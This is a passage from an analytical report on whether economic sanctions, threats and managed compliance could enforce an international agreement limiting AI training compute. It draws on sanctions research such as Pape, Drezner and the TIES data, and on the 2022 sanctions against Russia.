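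The two sides are largely answering different questions. Pape's question is more useful for an agreement that nobody intends to enforce by war, but his test is harsh on sanctions because he usually credits force when economic and military pressure coincide. For example, he attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. His test has the same gap that Drezner found in the survey, because he re-examined only its claimed successes.

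Baldwin argued in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that even if Pape were right about how often sanctions succeed, governments should not necessarily stop using them, because the alternatives may be worse. Studies of states that start wars put their success rate between 40 and 72 percent, and often leave out what the wars cost.

Suppose that stopping a rival is worth 100 units to a state. Suppose also that sanctions do the state 5 units of harm and succeed one time in ten, while an attack does it 80 units of harm and succeeds half the time. On average, sanctions then bring a net gain of 5, and an attack brings a net loss of 30. If success is worth 1,000, as it might be with superintelligence, sanctions bring a gain of 95 and an attack brings a gain of 420. If the attack also carries a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war that does 10,000 units of harm, it brings an average loss of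 80. The case for force over sanctions therefore depends on the value of stopping the rival and the risk of escalation, and nobody can estimate either well.

Baldwin also counts the harm a sanction does to a defiant target as a partial success, while Pape counts only failure. Pape has the stronger argument if the aim is to change that target's mind. But the other parties to an AI agreement might be less inclined to cheat after seeing a violator badly hurt.

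### Managing compliance instead of punishing breaches

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought this argument about penalties concerned a rare event. In *On Compliance* (1993), they acknowledge that nobody can measure how well states keep their treaties. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that. Chayes and Chayes think it is more useful to assume that states tend to comply.

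They argue that governments have too little time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, that officials follow rules by habit, and that anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the rest. They add that states negotiate treaties at length, with each other and among their own ministries, so the text already reflects many of their interests.

Chayes and Chayes believe that states often fail to comply because the rule was ambiguous, the government lacked the means to carry it out, or conditions changed. An AI agreement could easily run into such problems. For example, a cap on the compute used to train one model leaves unclear whether to count the compute that other models used to produce its training data, so two governments could in good faith reach different totals for the same system.

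Their later book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), rejects the search for treaties with "teeth". The book argues that sanctions are too costly and too hard to organise to enforce treaties reliably, and that states rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes also doubted the legitimacy of sanctions, because only major powers can impose them alone. That imbalance would be extreme with AI chips. Retaliating in kind is no better, because a state that answered a forbidden training run with one of its own would harm every party that had complied.

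Advocates of managed compliance would rather settle disputes by discussion, help weak governments with money and expertise, and make everyone's conduct visible. They argued that a high chance of discovery can deter even without sanctions, because it lowers a cheat's expected benefit. This is plausible for AI, where much of the benefit may come from being the only state with a certain model. If the others learn of a secret run early and start their own, the cheat gains less, but the agreement has collapsed.

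Political scientists have questioned whether management explains much of the high compliance with treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break. High compliance without enforcement may only mean that most treaties require little.

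Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each begin with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to cut it. Either can gain by cheating for one period, and the other then punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. Deeper cuts benefit both sides, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Two periods of punishment can support a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

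The figures come from an invented example, but the reasoning applies generally. The punishment must take away at least what the violator gained, and that gain may bear little relation to the harm done to others. A cap on AI that no developer expects to reach for years would be shallow and might need only the methods of Chayes and Chayes. A cap of 10^24 operations would be very deep, because developers passed that level years ago and would have to give up a great deal.

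The tariff model is too hopeful for AI in one respect, because it assumes that the other side can still punish a violator later, so that a long enough penalty can outweigh a quick gain. A state with a strategic monopoly might be impossible to punish. The threat would then have to stop the violation before it succeeded, and promising endless sanctions afterwards would not make it a stronger deterrent.

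Chayes and Chayes would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is "acceptable". That standard also fits badly here, because many treaties can survive a few breaches but an agreement to prevent superintelligence might not survive one. They also separate compliance from effectiveness. The members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Countries could likewise comply fully with a compute cap and still fail to prevent superintelligence if algorithms keep improving.

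Still, the managerial school is right that relying on threats risks punishing honest mistakes, which weakens deterrence in the same way as the false alarms that Baliga and colleagues describe. Discussion and technical help can resolve these mistakes first, leaving sanctions for a government that refuses inspection or plainly means to cheat. Chip restrictions can also be combined with managed compliance, but a state already under an embargo may see little reason to open its data centres to those who imposed it.

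### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how often sanctions have worked. Pape's five successes would justify looking for other tools if they were most of what sanctions have achieved. But if targets usually give in before the sender imposes sanctions, his count leaves out the best evidence that threats work. This dispute matters little to advocates of denial, since they do not expect the target to change its mind.

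Both an embargo and the threat of a future one lose their effect as the target learns to make its own chips. Those who favour sales think that an embargo speeds up this learning. Domestic chipmaking weakens the case for sabotage less, because home-made chips are as easy to bomb as imported ones, although a large and dispersed industry is harder to put out of action.

Speed matters for any policy that relies on changing a government's mind. Pape found that the eight cases he judged successful or unclear took an average of 14 months from the first sanctions to the concession, compared with 30 months for cases decided by force. He infers that sanctions work fairly quickly if they work at all. But the sample is very small, and a training run can finish in much less than 14 months. A sanction that took this long to work would usually be too late to prevent the run, so the threat of it would have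 to deter the government beforehand.

That makes credibility more important. A sender that threatens sanctions must convince the target that it will give up profitable trade, and one that threatens sabotage must convince the target that it will risk war. Denying chips now doesn't depend on the target believing a threat, as long as the sender can get its own exporters and allies to comply. Chayes and Chayes doubt that states will often accept the losses involved in punishing anyone, while Downs and colleagues see no evidence that a demanding agreement could last without such punishment.

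Finally, the positions assume different amounts of time. Negotiation and technical help take years, so they assume that a breach would do only limited damage in that time. An embargo is most useful if a delay of a few years would give governments the chance to agree on something better. MAIM is meant for the last months before superintelligence, when there may be too little time for economic pressure to work. Its critics reply that states should not let matters get that far.

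## Do threatened sanctions succeed more often than imposed ones?

Whether threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions depends on which cases researchers count. Targets gave in more often in disputes that ended before the sender imposed anything than in disputes where it imposed sanctions. One might expect this if targets that are going to yield usually do so at the threat. But the comparison leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions. Including them shrinks the advantage of threats, and in one large sample reverses it.

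### The early counts

The survey by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott deals almost entirely with imposed sanctions. In its 1990 edition, the success rate was 34 percent overall and 24 percent for sanctions imposed after 1973. Four of the five cases that ended at the threat stage were complete successes, but five cases are too few to establish a rate.

Drezner therefore studied 195 disputes in which American officials had to announce a threat before acting, so the record included threats as well as sanctions. The disputes concerned trade barriers between 1975 and 1994, labour standards in developing countries after 1988, and environmental rules from the mid-1970s on. He counted a success only if the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

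| Subject of dispute | Successes among disputes that ended at the threat | Successes among disputes with imposed sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in trade disputes alone is not quite statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold.

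However, the 135 disputes in the middle column leave out another 60 in which the United States made a threat, the target refused, and sanctions followed. With those included, threats worked in 90 of 195 disputes, or 46 percent, which is barely better than the 42 percent for imposed sanctions. Counting only the disputes that ended at the threat also makes threats look more successful the more often the sender carries them out. If the United States had imposed sanctions on every target that refused, the only disputes to end at the threat would have been successes, and the rate would have been 100 percent even if just one threat in fifty had worked.

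Drezner's main claim is better supported than his comparison of rates. Of the 115 successes, 90 came without any sanctions being imposed, so a survey of imposed sanctions would have missed them. Threats may also have contributed to the other 25. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the environmental cases, found that many targets changed course within days of being sanctioned, once they realised that the threat was not a bluff.

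### A data set that includes threats

Drezner's cases came from one sender and three kinds of dispute. The TIES project aimed to cover threats by any state on any subject. Its first release, in 2006, had 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes an update with 1,412 cases.

The team found likely cases by searching news archives and newspaper indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freezes". They summarised each one, and coders used the summaries to record who had threatened what, over which issue, and how the dispute ended. A case begins when a sender threatens or imposes a sanction and demands a change in the target's behaviour. The threat can be vague, and a bill before a legislature counts. If a threat goes unreported for a year, the coders treat the case as over.

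Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the cases and only made threats in the other 567. How often they succeeded depends heavily on the definition of success, and also on how one counts the 388 cases that were ongoing or whose outcome the coders could not determine.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
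| The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did, in the coders' judgment | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same data therefore give a success rate of 27 or 56 percent, depending on how success is defined. Much of the gap comes from 192 negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually also gave something up. Half a concession on tariffs may be worth about half as much as a full one, but a state that finished a forbidden training run and then agreed to stop there would have kept most of what it wanted. The strictest definition is therefore the best guide for a limit on AI, although it still includes partial concessions.

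Morgan and colleagues report that 262 of the 576 successes in the second row came at the threat stage and 314 came after the sender had imposed sanctions. If unknown outcomes count as failures, the success rate was 46 percent for cases that ended with a threat and 37 percent for cases with imposed sanctions. Drezner also found a higher success rate for threats, but with a much larger gap. This calculation again leaves out the threats that failed and led to sanctions.

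Morgan and Kobayashi followed 625 threats from the same data through each stage, using the strict definition. Targets gave in to 134 of the threats, or 21 percent. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 cases, and targets gave in to 93 of those sanctions, or 33 percent. By this count, imposed sanctions did better than threats. Drezner's method would put threats ahead again, at 39 percent, because it would count the 134 successes as a share of only the 340 disputes that ended without sanctions.

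In 206 disputes, the target did not give in, and the sender backed down, accepted a compromise or let the matter drop instead of imposing sanctions. Many of these threats were probably bluffs, and the targets may have known it. Excluding these disputes raises the success rate for threats to 32 percent, about the same as for imposed sanctions. That is probably a little too high for serious threats, because some of the 134 successful threats may have been bluffs too.

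The higher rate for imposed sanctions is consistent with the argument about selection. In the earlier example of the Morgan and Miers model, the target yielded to 25 of 100 threats and to 20 of 60 imposed sanctions, which also gives rates of 25 and 33 percent. The argument requires only that many of the sender's successes come before it imposes sanctions, as 59 percent did in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample.

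### Which threats succeed

Averages like these combine very different kinds of threats, and researchers have long disagreed about what makes some succeed. One reason is that a statistical result can depend on which other factors the researcher takes into account. For instance, studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether sanctions are more successful against allies.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, dealt with this by testing every combination of 18 factors from earlier research, such as the target's trade with the sender and whether the sender was a democracy. This gave 262,143 statistical models, with each factor appearing in 131,072 of them. They called a factor robust if its estimated effect had the same direction and was statistically significant almost regardless of which other factors were in the model. They used the first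 version of TIES and counted negotiated settlements as successes.

Senders succeeded more often when the sanction would do major or severe economic damage to the target, and when they acted through an international institution. Both results were robust for the 664 threats and for the 510 imposed sanctions. The first conflicts with Pape's finding that more damage did not bring more success, but Pape had far fewer cases, left out trade disputes and required much stronger evidence that sanctions had caused the success. The second is encouraging for an AI agreement, which would probably have an institution behind it. In the updated data, senders that acted together succeeded in 51 percent of cases with a known outcome, compared with 31 percent for those that acted alone.

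Neither result shows that the factor caused the success. Senders may find it easier to gather partners or win over an institution when the target is isolated or the demand is modest, and in those cases the target might have given in anyway. Running 262,143 models does not remove this problem if none of the 18 factors captures those conditions.

Some of the less stable results are also relevant to chips. Threats to restrict exports to the target tended to succeed less often than other threats, though this result was statistically significant in only about half of the models. But these threats covered goods of every kind, few of them as hard to replace as advanced AI chips. Threats worked somewhat better when the sender also offered a benefit. Morgan and Kobayashi found that a clear demand made success considerably more likely, which is a point in favour of a numerical cap on compute.

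A target might yield to a threat because it fears the economic damage, because the threat convinces it that the sender is determined, or because it knows that voters would punish the sender's leaders for backing down. All three explanations fit Israel's 1991 agreement to freeze settlement building in the occupied territories after the United States threatened to withhold $10 billion in loans. According to *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021), Whang, McLean and Kuberski tested the first two explanations in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanctions Threats* (2013) and found support for the fear of economic damage. They measured the possible damage by total trade between the two states, which is crude because sanctions seldom cut off all trade.

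Walentek and colleagues measured the expected damage from each threat using predictions in news reports. They estimated how well the target could judge the sender's determination by counting the steps between the two states in the worldwide network of alliances, where direct allies are one step apart. They used the sender's level of democracy as a stand-in for pressure from voters. Threats and imposed sanctions both succeeded more often when the expected damage was greater, so greater damage did not favour either. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two states were closely linked by alliances and when the sender was more democratic.

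This would be a bad sign for threats between the United States and China, which are not close in that network. But threats by allies and democracies may look better mainly because the sanctions they impose do worse, not because their threats are more effective. In Morgan and Kobayashi's main models, threats by democracies were no more successful than other threats, while sanctions imposed by democracies were less successful than other sanctions. They found the same contrast for states with similar alliances. One would expect this if states that know each other well settle most of their disputes early and impose sanctions only in the hardest ones.

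### Threats that nobody records

An AI agreement would probably contain a standing threat, meaning a penalty written down in advance for any party that breaks the limit. TIES is poorly suited to measuring how well such threats work. American law, for instance, threatens sanctions against any state that tests a nuclear device, but a state that was complying when the law took effect enters the data only if it later tests one. Morgan and colleagues left out the states that kept complying because most were never going to do what the law forbids, and counting them all would greatly exaggerate its effect.

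Suppose a law of this kind applies to 100 states, 90 of which have no wish to test a nuclear weapon. Of the other ten, eight hold back because of the law and two test anyway, so the threat has worked in 80 percent of the cases where it mattered. Under the TIES rules, only the two tests would appear, while counting every state that complied as a success would give a rate of 98 percent. To get the correct figure, a researcher would have to know which states had wanted to test.

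Coders can also misjudge recorded threats when the target complies quietly. If a target drops its plan without announcing it and the sender stops mentioning the threat, the press may have nothing more to report, and coders could easily conclude that the sender lost interest. A private threat may enter the data only after it has failed. TIES contains many sanctions with no recorded threat before them, and Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the senders had often threatened the target privately.

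For these reasons, the recorded rates probably understate deterrence, but nobody can say by how much. The 21 percent comes mostly from public demands that a state change something it is already doing, so it doesn't measure the chance that a standing penalty will keep a state from starting a forbidden training run.

### Whether a threat would have done better in the same case

Even perfect data on past disputes would not show what would have happened if the sender had acted differently. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, half the targets would give in to either a threat or a sanction, and the other half would never give in. A sender that threatens first wins 50 disputes, then imposes sanctions on the other 50 targets and wins none. Threats therefore have a success rate of 50 percent and sanctions a rate of zero. If the sender instead imposed sanctions on all 100 targets without warning,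 it would win the same 50 disputes. Threatening first spares both sides the sanctions in those 50 disputes, but it does not change any target's decision.

The timing of a target's concession matters a great deal for AI limits, because a state that yields only after violating them may already have the prohibited model. None of the success rates in these studies account for that timing.

Senders also choose which states to threaten. If they mostly choose states that seem likely to yield, the average success rate is a poor guide to how a threat would work against a state they haven't threatened. Morgan and Kobayashi tried to correct for this by adding every pair of states in every year, about 847,000 observations, and estimating which ones led to a threat. Rich states threatened more often, and nearby states and trading partners were more likely to be threatened. The correction requires factors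 that affect whether a sender makes a threat but not whether the threat works. Morgan and Kobayashi used the sender's wealth, the distance between the two states and whether they were in a military dispute. All three could plausibly affect how a target responds, which would make the correction unreliable.

Thies Niemeier and Gerald Schneider of the University of Konstanz used a statistical model to estimate how tougher sanctions on Egypt, Burundi, Mali and Russia would have turned out, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political sanctions*, a press release about their study. They estimate that severe European Union sanctions in 2014 would have made Russia more willing to negotiate, though probably not to leave Crimea. They also estimate that tougher American sanctions would have achieved little, partly because the United States sometimes imposes them on countries that depend little on its economy.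 Niemeier adds that countries tend to back down when the United States threatens them.

But the study compares mild sanctions with severe ones, not sanctions with threats, and its estimates, too, rest on past cases that senders selected. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, concluded from cases between 1935 and 2022 that damaging a target's economy is much easier than changing its policy. That is a warning about imposed sanctions, but it doesn't show how the same targets would have responded to a firmer threat beforehand.

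### Disputes over security

A limit on AI would affect each party's military power, so disputes over security are probably the closest parallel, but they make up a minority of the evidence. Drezner's 195 disputes include none, and 48 percent of the cases in the updated TIES data are purely about trade. Many of the other TIES cases also have little to do with security. Of the 186 non-trade cases that began between 2000 and 2005, 71 were American threats against members of the International Criminal Court to get them to exempt American citizens from prosecution.

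Drezner argues that trade disputes are still a fair test because most of the foreign policy cases in the older survey also involved modest demands. He also expects higher stakes to make both threats and imposed sanctions fail more often, without changing which of the two works better. Even if he is right, a government that wants to rely on a threat needs to know how often it will work, and that depends heavily on the stakes.

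In Morgan and Kobayashi's simplest model, a threat that would do the sender little economic harm has about an 11 percent chance of success in disputes over security and about a 23 percent chance in other disputes. If carrying out the threat would seriously harm the sender, the chance is about 8 percent even when security is not at stake. Neither effect is very robust. The effect of the sender's losses is no longer statistically significant once the model includes other features of the two states, and the effect of security weakens when they correct for which threats senders choose to make. Still, both results suggest that a threat to stop selling chips to a major power would have a poor chance of success, because the stakes would be high for the target and the sender's companies would lose heavily.

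Bapat and colleagues found the opposite. In their models, threats over important issues were more likely to succeed, and this result was robust. Their category of important issues was broader and included human rights, attempts to bring down a government and the spread of weapons. They also counted negotiated settlements as successes, but this probably does not explain the difference, because Morgan and Kobayashi got much the same results when they counted them too. The disagreement is unresolved, so the 11 percent is at most a rough indication.

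Drezner also offers some evidence that surveys miss successful threats over foreign policy. The older survey listed five uses of sanctions by Russia in the 1990s, two of them successful. Drezner found 39 uses or threats, with a success rate of 59 percent. Some of the threats helped persuade Russia's neighbours to hand over nuclear weapons. But those neighbours depended heavily on Russia, while a country such as China does not depend heavily on any single supplier.

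The most relevant disputes are those in which a government wants to build a powerful weapon and others threaten to punish it, but none of these studies examines them separately. Morgan and Kobayashi's security category excludes them, while Bapat and colleagues include the spread of weapons but group it with several very different issues. Better evidence would have to come from the fairly small number of states that have considered building nuclear weapons, including those that gave up the idea before anyone openly threatened them.

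## Does a fast conditional penalty deter better than steady pressure?

A government that threatens sanctions must decide how soon the penalty should follow a violation and whether to impose all of it at once. Many specialists advise speed, but they can mean several things by it, which do not always go together. The government may enact the penalty soon after the violation, impose it in full at once instead of building up to it, or choose one that the target will feel quickly.

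| Measure | From offence to enactment | Severity at the start | From enactment to serious loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN embargo on Iraq, 1990 | Four days | Nearly complete | Weeks |
| Limits on oil technology for Russia, 2014 | Four months or more | Narrow | Years |
| Freeze of Russia's central bank reserves, 2022 | Four days | About $300 billion | Days |
| Price cap on Russian oil, 2022 | Nine months | Partial | Weeks |

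The embargo on Iraq, which van Bergeijk (2019) calls almost watertight, was fast in every sense, whereas the 2014 limits on oil technology were deliberately slow. According to *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of 20 American pressure campaigns, the limits covered Arctic, deepwater and shale projects that were not yet producing, because Western governments did not want to disrupt the oil market.

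A ban on selling AI chips could be quick to enact and complete from the start, but slow to hurt a state with a large stockpile. Leaders also tend to care less about distant losses. If a leader discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a loss of 100 two years from now counts as about 83 today. At 30 percent, it counts as about 59.

### What steady pressure has left to threaten

A penalty that stays in force whatever the target does cannot deter, so a sender that already applies steady pressure has to deter by promising relief or threatening escalation. It can run out of both options. By 2007, the United States had cut almost all its commercial ties with Iran and North Korea. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the third edition of the survey that Pape disputed, noted that the United States had little remaining economic leverage over either country.

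Relief loses value more gradually, so the longer sanctions last, the less the target gains by complying to end them. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, point out that a country under sanctions moves workers and machinery into making what it used to import, and would have to pay to move them back to benefit from trade again.

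Lifting sanctions may also be worth less to a country when they are easy to restore. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States waived many sanctions without repealing the laws behind them, so that it could restore them if Iran broke its promises. Kilcrease considers this a sensible negotiating position, but it left companies too uncertain to make long-term investments in Iran, and the economy recovered more slowly than Iran had hoped. A country whose chip supply could be cut off suddenly would likewise have reason to keep funding its own chip industry, even while it complied with limits on AI.

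### What the timing studies measured

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to "slam the hammer" rather than tighten sanctions gradually. In their data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national product, and failed ones 1.6 percent. Successful sanctions lasted an average of 4.4 years, and failed ones 8.4. They argue that gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers, make new alliances and rally its public. This advice is common; CNAS (2019), for example, recommended major and immediate damage so that governments have less chance to adjust.

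But neither comparison measures how suddenly the sanctions came. A sender could impose a loss of 3.3 percent in a week or build up to it over five years. The cost averages also leave out the UN sanctions on Iraq, probably the clearest example of the hammer, because the losses there were so extreme. In December 1990 three members of the team argued in the *Washington Post* that those sanctions would work. The Gulf War began less than six weeks later, so nobody learned whether sanctions alone would have got Iraq out of Kuwait. Drezner's *How not to sanction* (2022) examines the sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the American sanctions on Iran from 2018. Both did crippling damage without winning any observable concession, which Drezner blames partly on unclear demands.

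Sanctions meant to weaken a target's military power, the category closest to an AI limit, follow the same pattern as the overall averages. The successes cost the target 2.1 percent of its national product and the failures 0.7 percent. However, 78 percent of the successes also involved military or covert action, compared with 35 percent of the failures, so the higher cost may not explain why they succeeded.

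Duration is an even weaker guide because it is partly a result of success. Sanctions usually end soon after the target gives in, while a sender whose sanctions aren't working may keep them for decades to avoid admitting failure. If half of all targets would give in within a year to any sanction and the rest never would, every success would come in the first year, whether the sender had acted suddenly or gradually. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that success affects duration. They also found that sanctions between former friends lasted about four years on average and others more than eight, and that sanctions lasted more than 13 years when another major power helped the target.

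Researchers disagree on how quickly successful sanctions work. In *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (1995), van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk used the survey's 1990 edition and found that more than half of the successes took two years or longer. Dizaji and van Bergeijk later found that 55 percent came within two years, using the third edition and counting only sanctions since 1945. The different periods may explain part of this gap, but the dates are also unreliable. One critic found that rounding had made nearly a tenth of the episodes in the older data look at least four times as long as they were. Hovi and colleagues add that the early editions mostly examined one factor at a time, and that later studies of several factors together cast doubt on the results.

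Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk offer a theory of why time can help or hurt the sender. While sanctions are in force, the target learns that the sender is serious, which gives it more reason to comply, but its economy also adjusts, which weakens that reason. In their main numerical example, the target gains 1 unit per period from its misconduct. Under sanctions it would permanently lose 1.5 units per period, plus an additional amount that starts at 1.5 and shrinks by a fifth each period. The target initially sees a 50 percent chance of sanctions in the next period and decides to hold out. After five periods of sanctions, its estimate has risen to 63 percent and it gives in. If its estimate had started at 59 percent, it would have complied at once, and the sender would not have had to impose sanctions.

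The permanent damage matters most in the long run. If it were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the target would hold out for 63 periods. If it were 0.9, which is less than the misconduct is worth, the target would hold out forever. Steady pressure therefore works in this model only if it does damage that the target cannot adjust to, and a slightly more believable threat at the start can make years of pressure unnecessary.

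In the model, announcing sanctions in advance also makes the target less likely to comply, because a target that knows when they will begin can adjust beforehand while continuing its misconduct. A standing penalty for breaking an AI limit may be worse, because the violator decides when to break the limit and can prepare for as long as it likes. It would have to give up some profitable trade while it prepared, and other states might notice. Still, the chance to prepare is a drawback of the openness that Hovi and colleagues recommend.

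Dizaji and van Bergeijk looked for the same fading effect in annual data on Iran from the 1960s to the 2000s. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. They represented an oil boycott as a sudden fall in oil income per person and traced how that fall affected government spending, imports, investment, national income and a score for how democratic the political system was.

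In the fullest model of an earlier version, *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012), national income per person fell for five years before it began to recover. The democracy score rose at first, but the rise was statistically significant only in the first year. From the seventh year the effect was negative but not statistically significant. In the published version, the rise is significant for two years and the effect turns negative after six to seven years.

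These results provide little evidence about deterrence. The model contains no threats, and a more democratic Iran would not necessarily have given up its nuclear programme. Oil income also falls for reasons other than sanctions, and the data cover fewer than 50 years, including a revolution and a long war. The finding that the economic damage fades is better supported, and it suggests that a sender should not expect unchanged sanctions to keep exerting the same pressure.

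None of these studies makes a controlled comparison of fast conditional penalties and steady pressure. That would require similar targets facing the same total loss, some threatened with sanctions and others already under them.

### Raising the pain in steps

Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the American team that negotiated with Iran in 2013 and 2014, prefers an approach closer to gradually increasing pressure. In *The Art of Sanctions* (2017), he describes a contest between the pain that sanctions cause and the target's resolve to resist. He argues that the sender should first study what the target values and where it is vulnerable, then increase the pain in steps, adjusting the measures as the target's resolve changes. Throughout, the sender should make clear what the target has to do to end the sanctions, and be ready to accept that the strategy has failed.

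This approach suits a sender that does not know in advance which measures will hurt. In 2010, the United States tried to restrict Iran's petrol imports, but Iran reduced its consumption and refined more petrol. The United States could then turn to other measures.

Increasing pressure gradually can also make it easier to keep partners. Under a 2012 American law, foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil risked sanctions, but a country could protect its banks by reducing its purchases significantly over time. According to Kilcrease, this gave importers such as China, India and Japan time to find other suppliers, while American officials worked with Saudi Arabia to ensure there was enough oil. Iran's exports fell by nearly half within a few years. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on economic recovery and relief from sanctions, and two years later his government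 signed the nuclear agreement.

Nephew's approach also involves conditional threats, because each step implies a threat of the next one, but it is slow. While the pressure on Iran increased, its number of centrifuges for enriching uranium grew about sixfold, from about 3,000 in late 2007 to about 19,000 in late 2013, when it accepted interim limits. A state that broke an AI limit could finish its training run long before the state imposing sanctions had worked through the steps. It is also unclear how much sanctions contributed to Iran's acceptance of limits. Kilcrease reports that officials involved in the talks thought the threat of military strikes was essential to their leverage.

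Others defend long campaigns because quick ones often disappoint. In ERR News' *Investigator*, an article from Estonia's public broadcaster, the sanctions expert Tom Keatinge compares sanctions to a marathon and criticises Europe for imposing them on Russia in 2014 and then largely forgetting them. His argument concerns sanctions already in force. Persistence may wear down a violator, but it deters the next violation only if other states see it and expect the same treatment.

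### The threats against Russia

When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in late 2021, Western governments tried to deter an invasion by threatening a large penalty if it happened. On 7 December President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin of strong economic measures, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States was prepared to do things it had not done in 2014. A few days later the foreign ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies warned of "massive consequences and severe cost". On 25 January 2022 an American official told reporters that "the gradualism of the past is out" and that the sanctions would start with the harshest measures.

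Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, wanted sanctions before the invasion. At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February, he asked Western leaders what they were waiting for and said that Ukraine would not need their sanctions after the bombing had begun. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, had already argued against this in a television interview in January, saying that the sanctions would lose their deterrent effect if they were triggered then.

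Blinken's argument is correct if sanctions, once imposed, are likely to stay. Suppose the full package would cost Russia 100. If the West holds it in reserve, and the chance of imposing it is 0.8 after an invasion and 0.1 otherwise, as before, Russia has 70 at stake (80 minus 10). If the West instead imposes the package early and promises to lift it once Russia withdraws its troops from the border, the amount at stake depends on how reliable Moscow thinks the promise is. At 90 percent, Russia has 90 at stake, which is better than the threat, but at 30 percent it has only 30.

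Moscow had little reason to expect relief. The 2014 sanctions were still in force, although partly because Russia still held Crimea. But Zelensky's case for early sanctions also had merit, because they would have shown that the West was willing to act. Western governments could have imposed a small part of the package and kept the rest in reserve. American senators considered a bill that might have done this, but could not agree on which sanctions, if any, should come before an invasion.

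On 21 February Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine and ordered troops into them. The next day Germany suspended its approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and the United States and the European Union announced limited sanctions. The full invasion began on 24 February. Within four days, Western governments had restricted exports of advanced technology to Russia, frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international payments. The European Union announced five packages of sanctions in less than six weeks, but van Bergeijk (2022), in *Hoe de sancties tegen Rusland wel werkend te krijgen*, thought it was deciding too slowly.

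The ruble lost about half its value within days, and the central bank raised interest rates to 20 percent to stop money leaving the country. But the ruble soon recovered most of its losses. In April the International Monetary Fund predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent in 2022, but the first official estimate was a drop of 2.1 percent. Kilcrease gives some of the credit to Russia's central bankers. Russia also kept earning foreign currency from oil and gas, because Europe depended on them too heavily to stop buying at once.

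Some of the gaps resulted from acting quickly. World Politics Review notes that the first measures are often imperfect and that governments refine them as they find weaknesses. In this case, they were still trying to close loopholes in 2023.

### Why the threat did not stop the invasion

One possible reason is that the threat of "massive consequences" was vague. On 19 January Biden suggested publicly that the allies might disagree about how to respond to a "minor incursion", though he corrected himself the next day. The confusion might have encouraged a small attack, but it does not explain a full invasion, which the West was widely expected to punish. The size of the penalty was less clear. Governments had not publicly threatened to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves, and Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March that nobody could have predicted the freeze.

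Moscow may also have doubted that the West would accept losses of its own, since the sanctions of 2014 had been mild and Europe still needed Russian gas. If so, the threat failed because Moscow misjudged Western resolve. In Hovi and colleagues' theory, a target that makes this mistake should give way once the sanctions prove it wrong. Russia learned within a week how far the West would go, but it continued the war. This is evidence against misjudgment as the main cause, but it is not conclusive. The sanctions had a harder task once the invasion had begun, because withdrawing would have been much more humiliating for Putin than never invading.

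Preparation probably reduced the expected loss. After 2014, Russia built up its reserves, relied more on state-owned banks and replaced some imports with its own products. These steps made it less dependent on the West, and Kilcrease considers them important to how it withstood the 2022 sanctions. But Russia had left about half of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them. It had apparently prepared for a larger version of the 2014 sanctions rather than the ones imposed in 2022.

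Russia may also have expected sanctions whatever it did. On 18 February Putin said that the West would always find a pretext for them, because its real aim was to hold back Russia's development. He had an obvious reason to say this in public, so he may not have believed it. If he did, the threat gave him little reason to show restraint, however severe it was.

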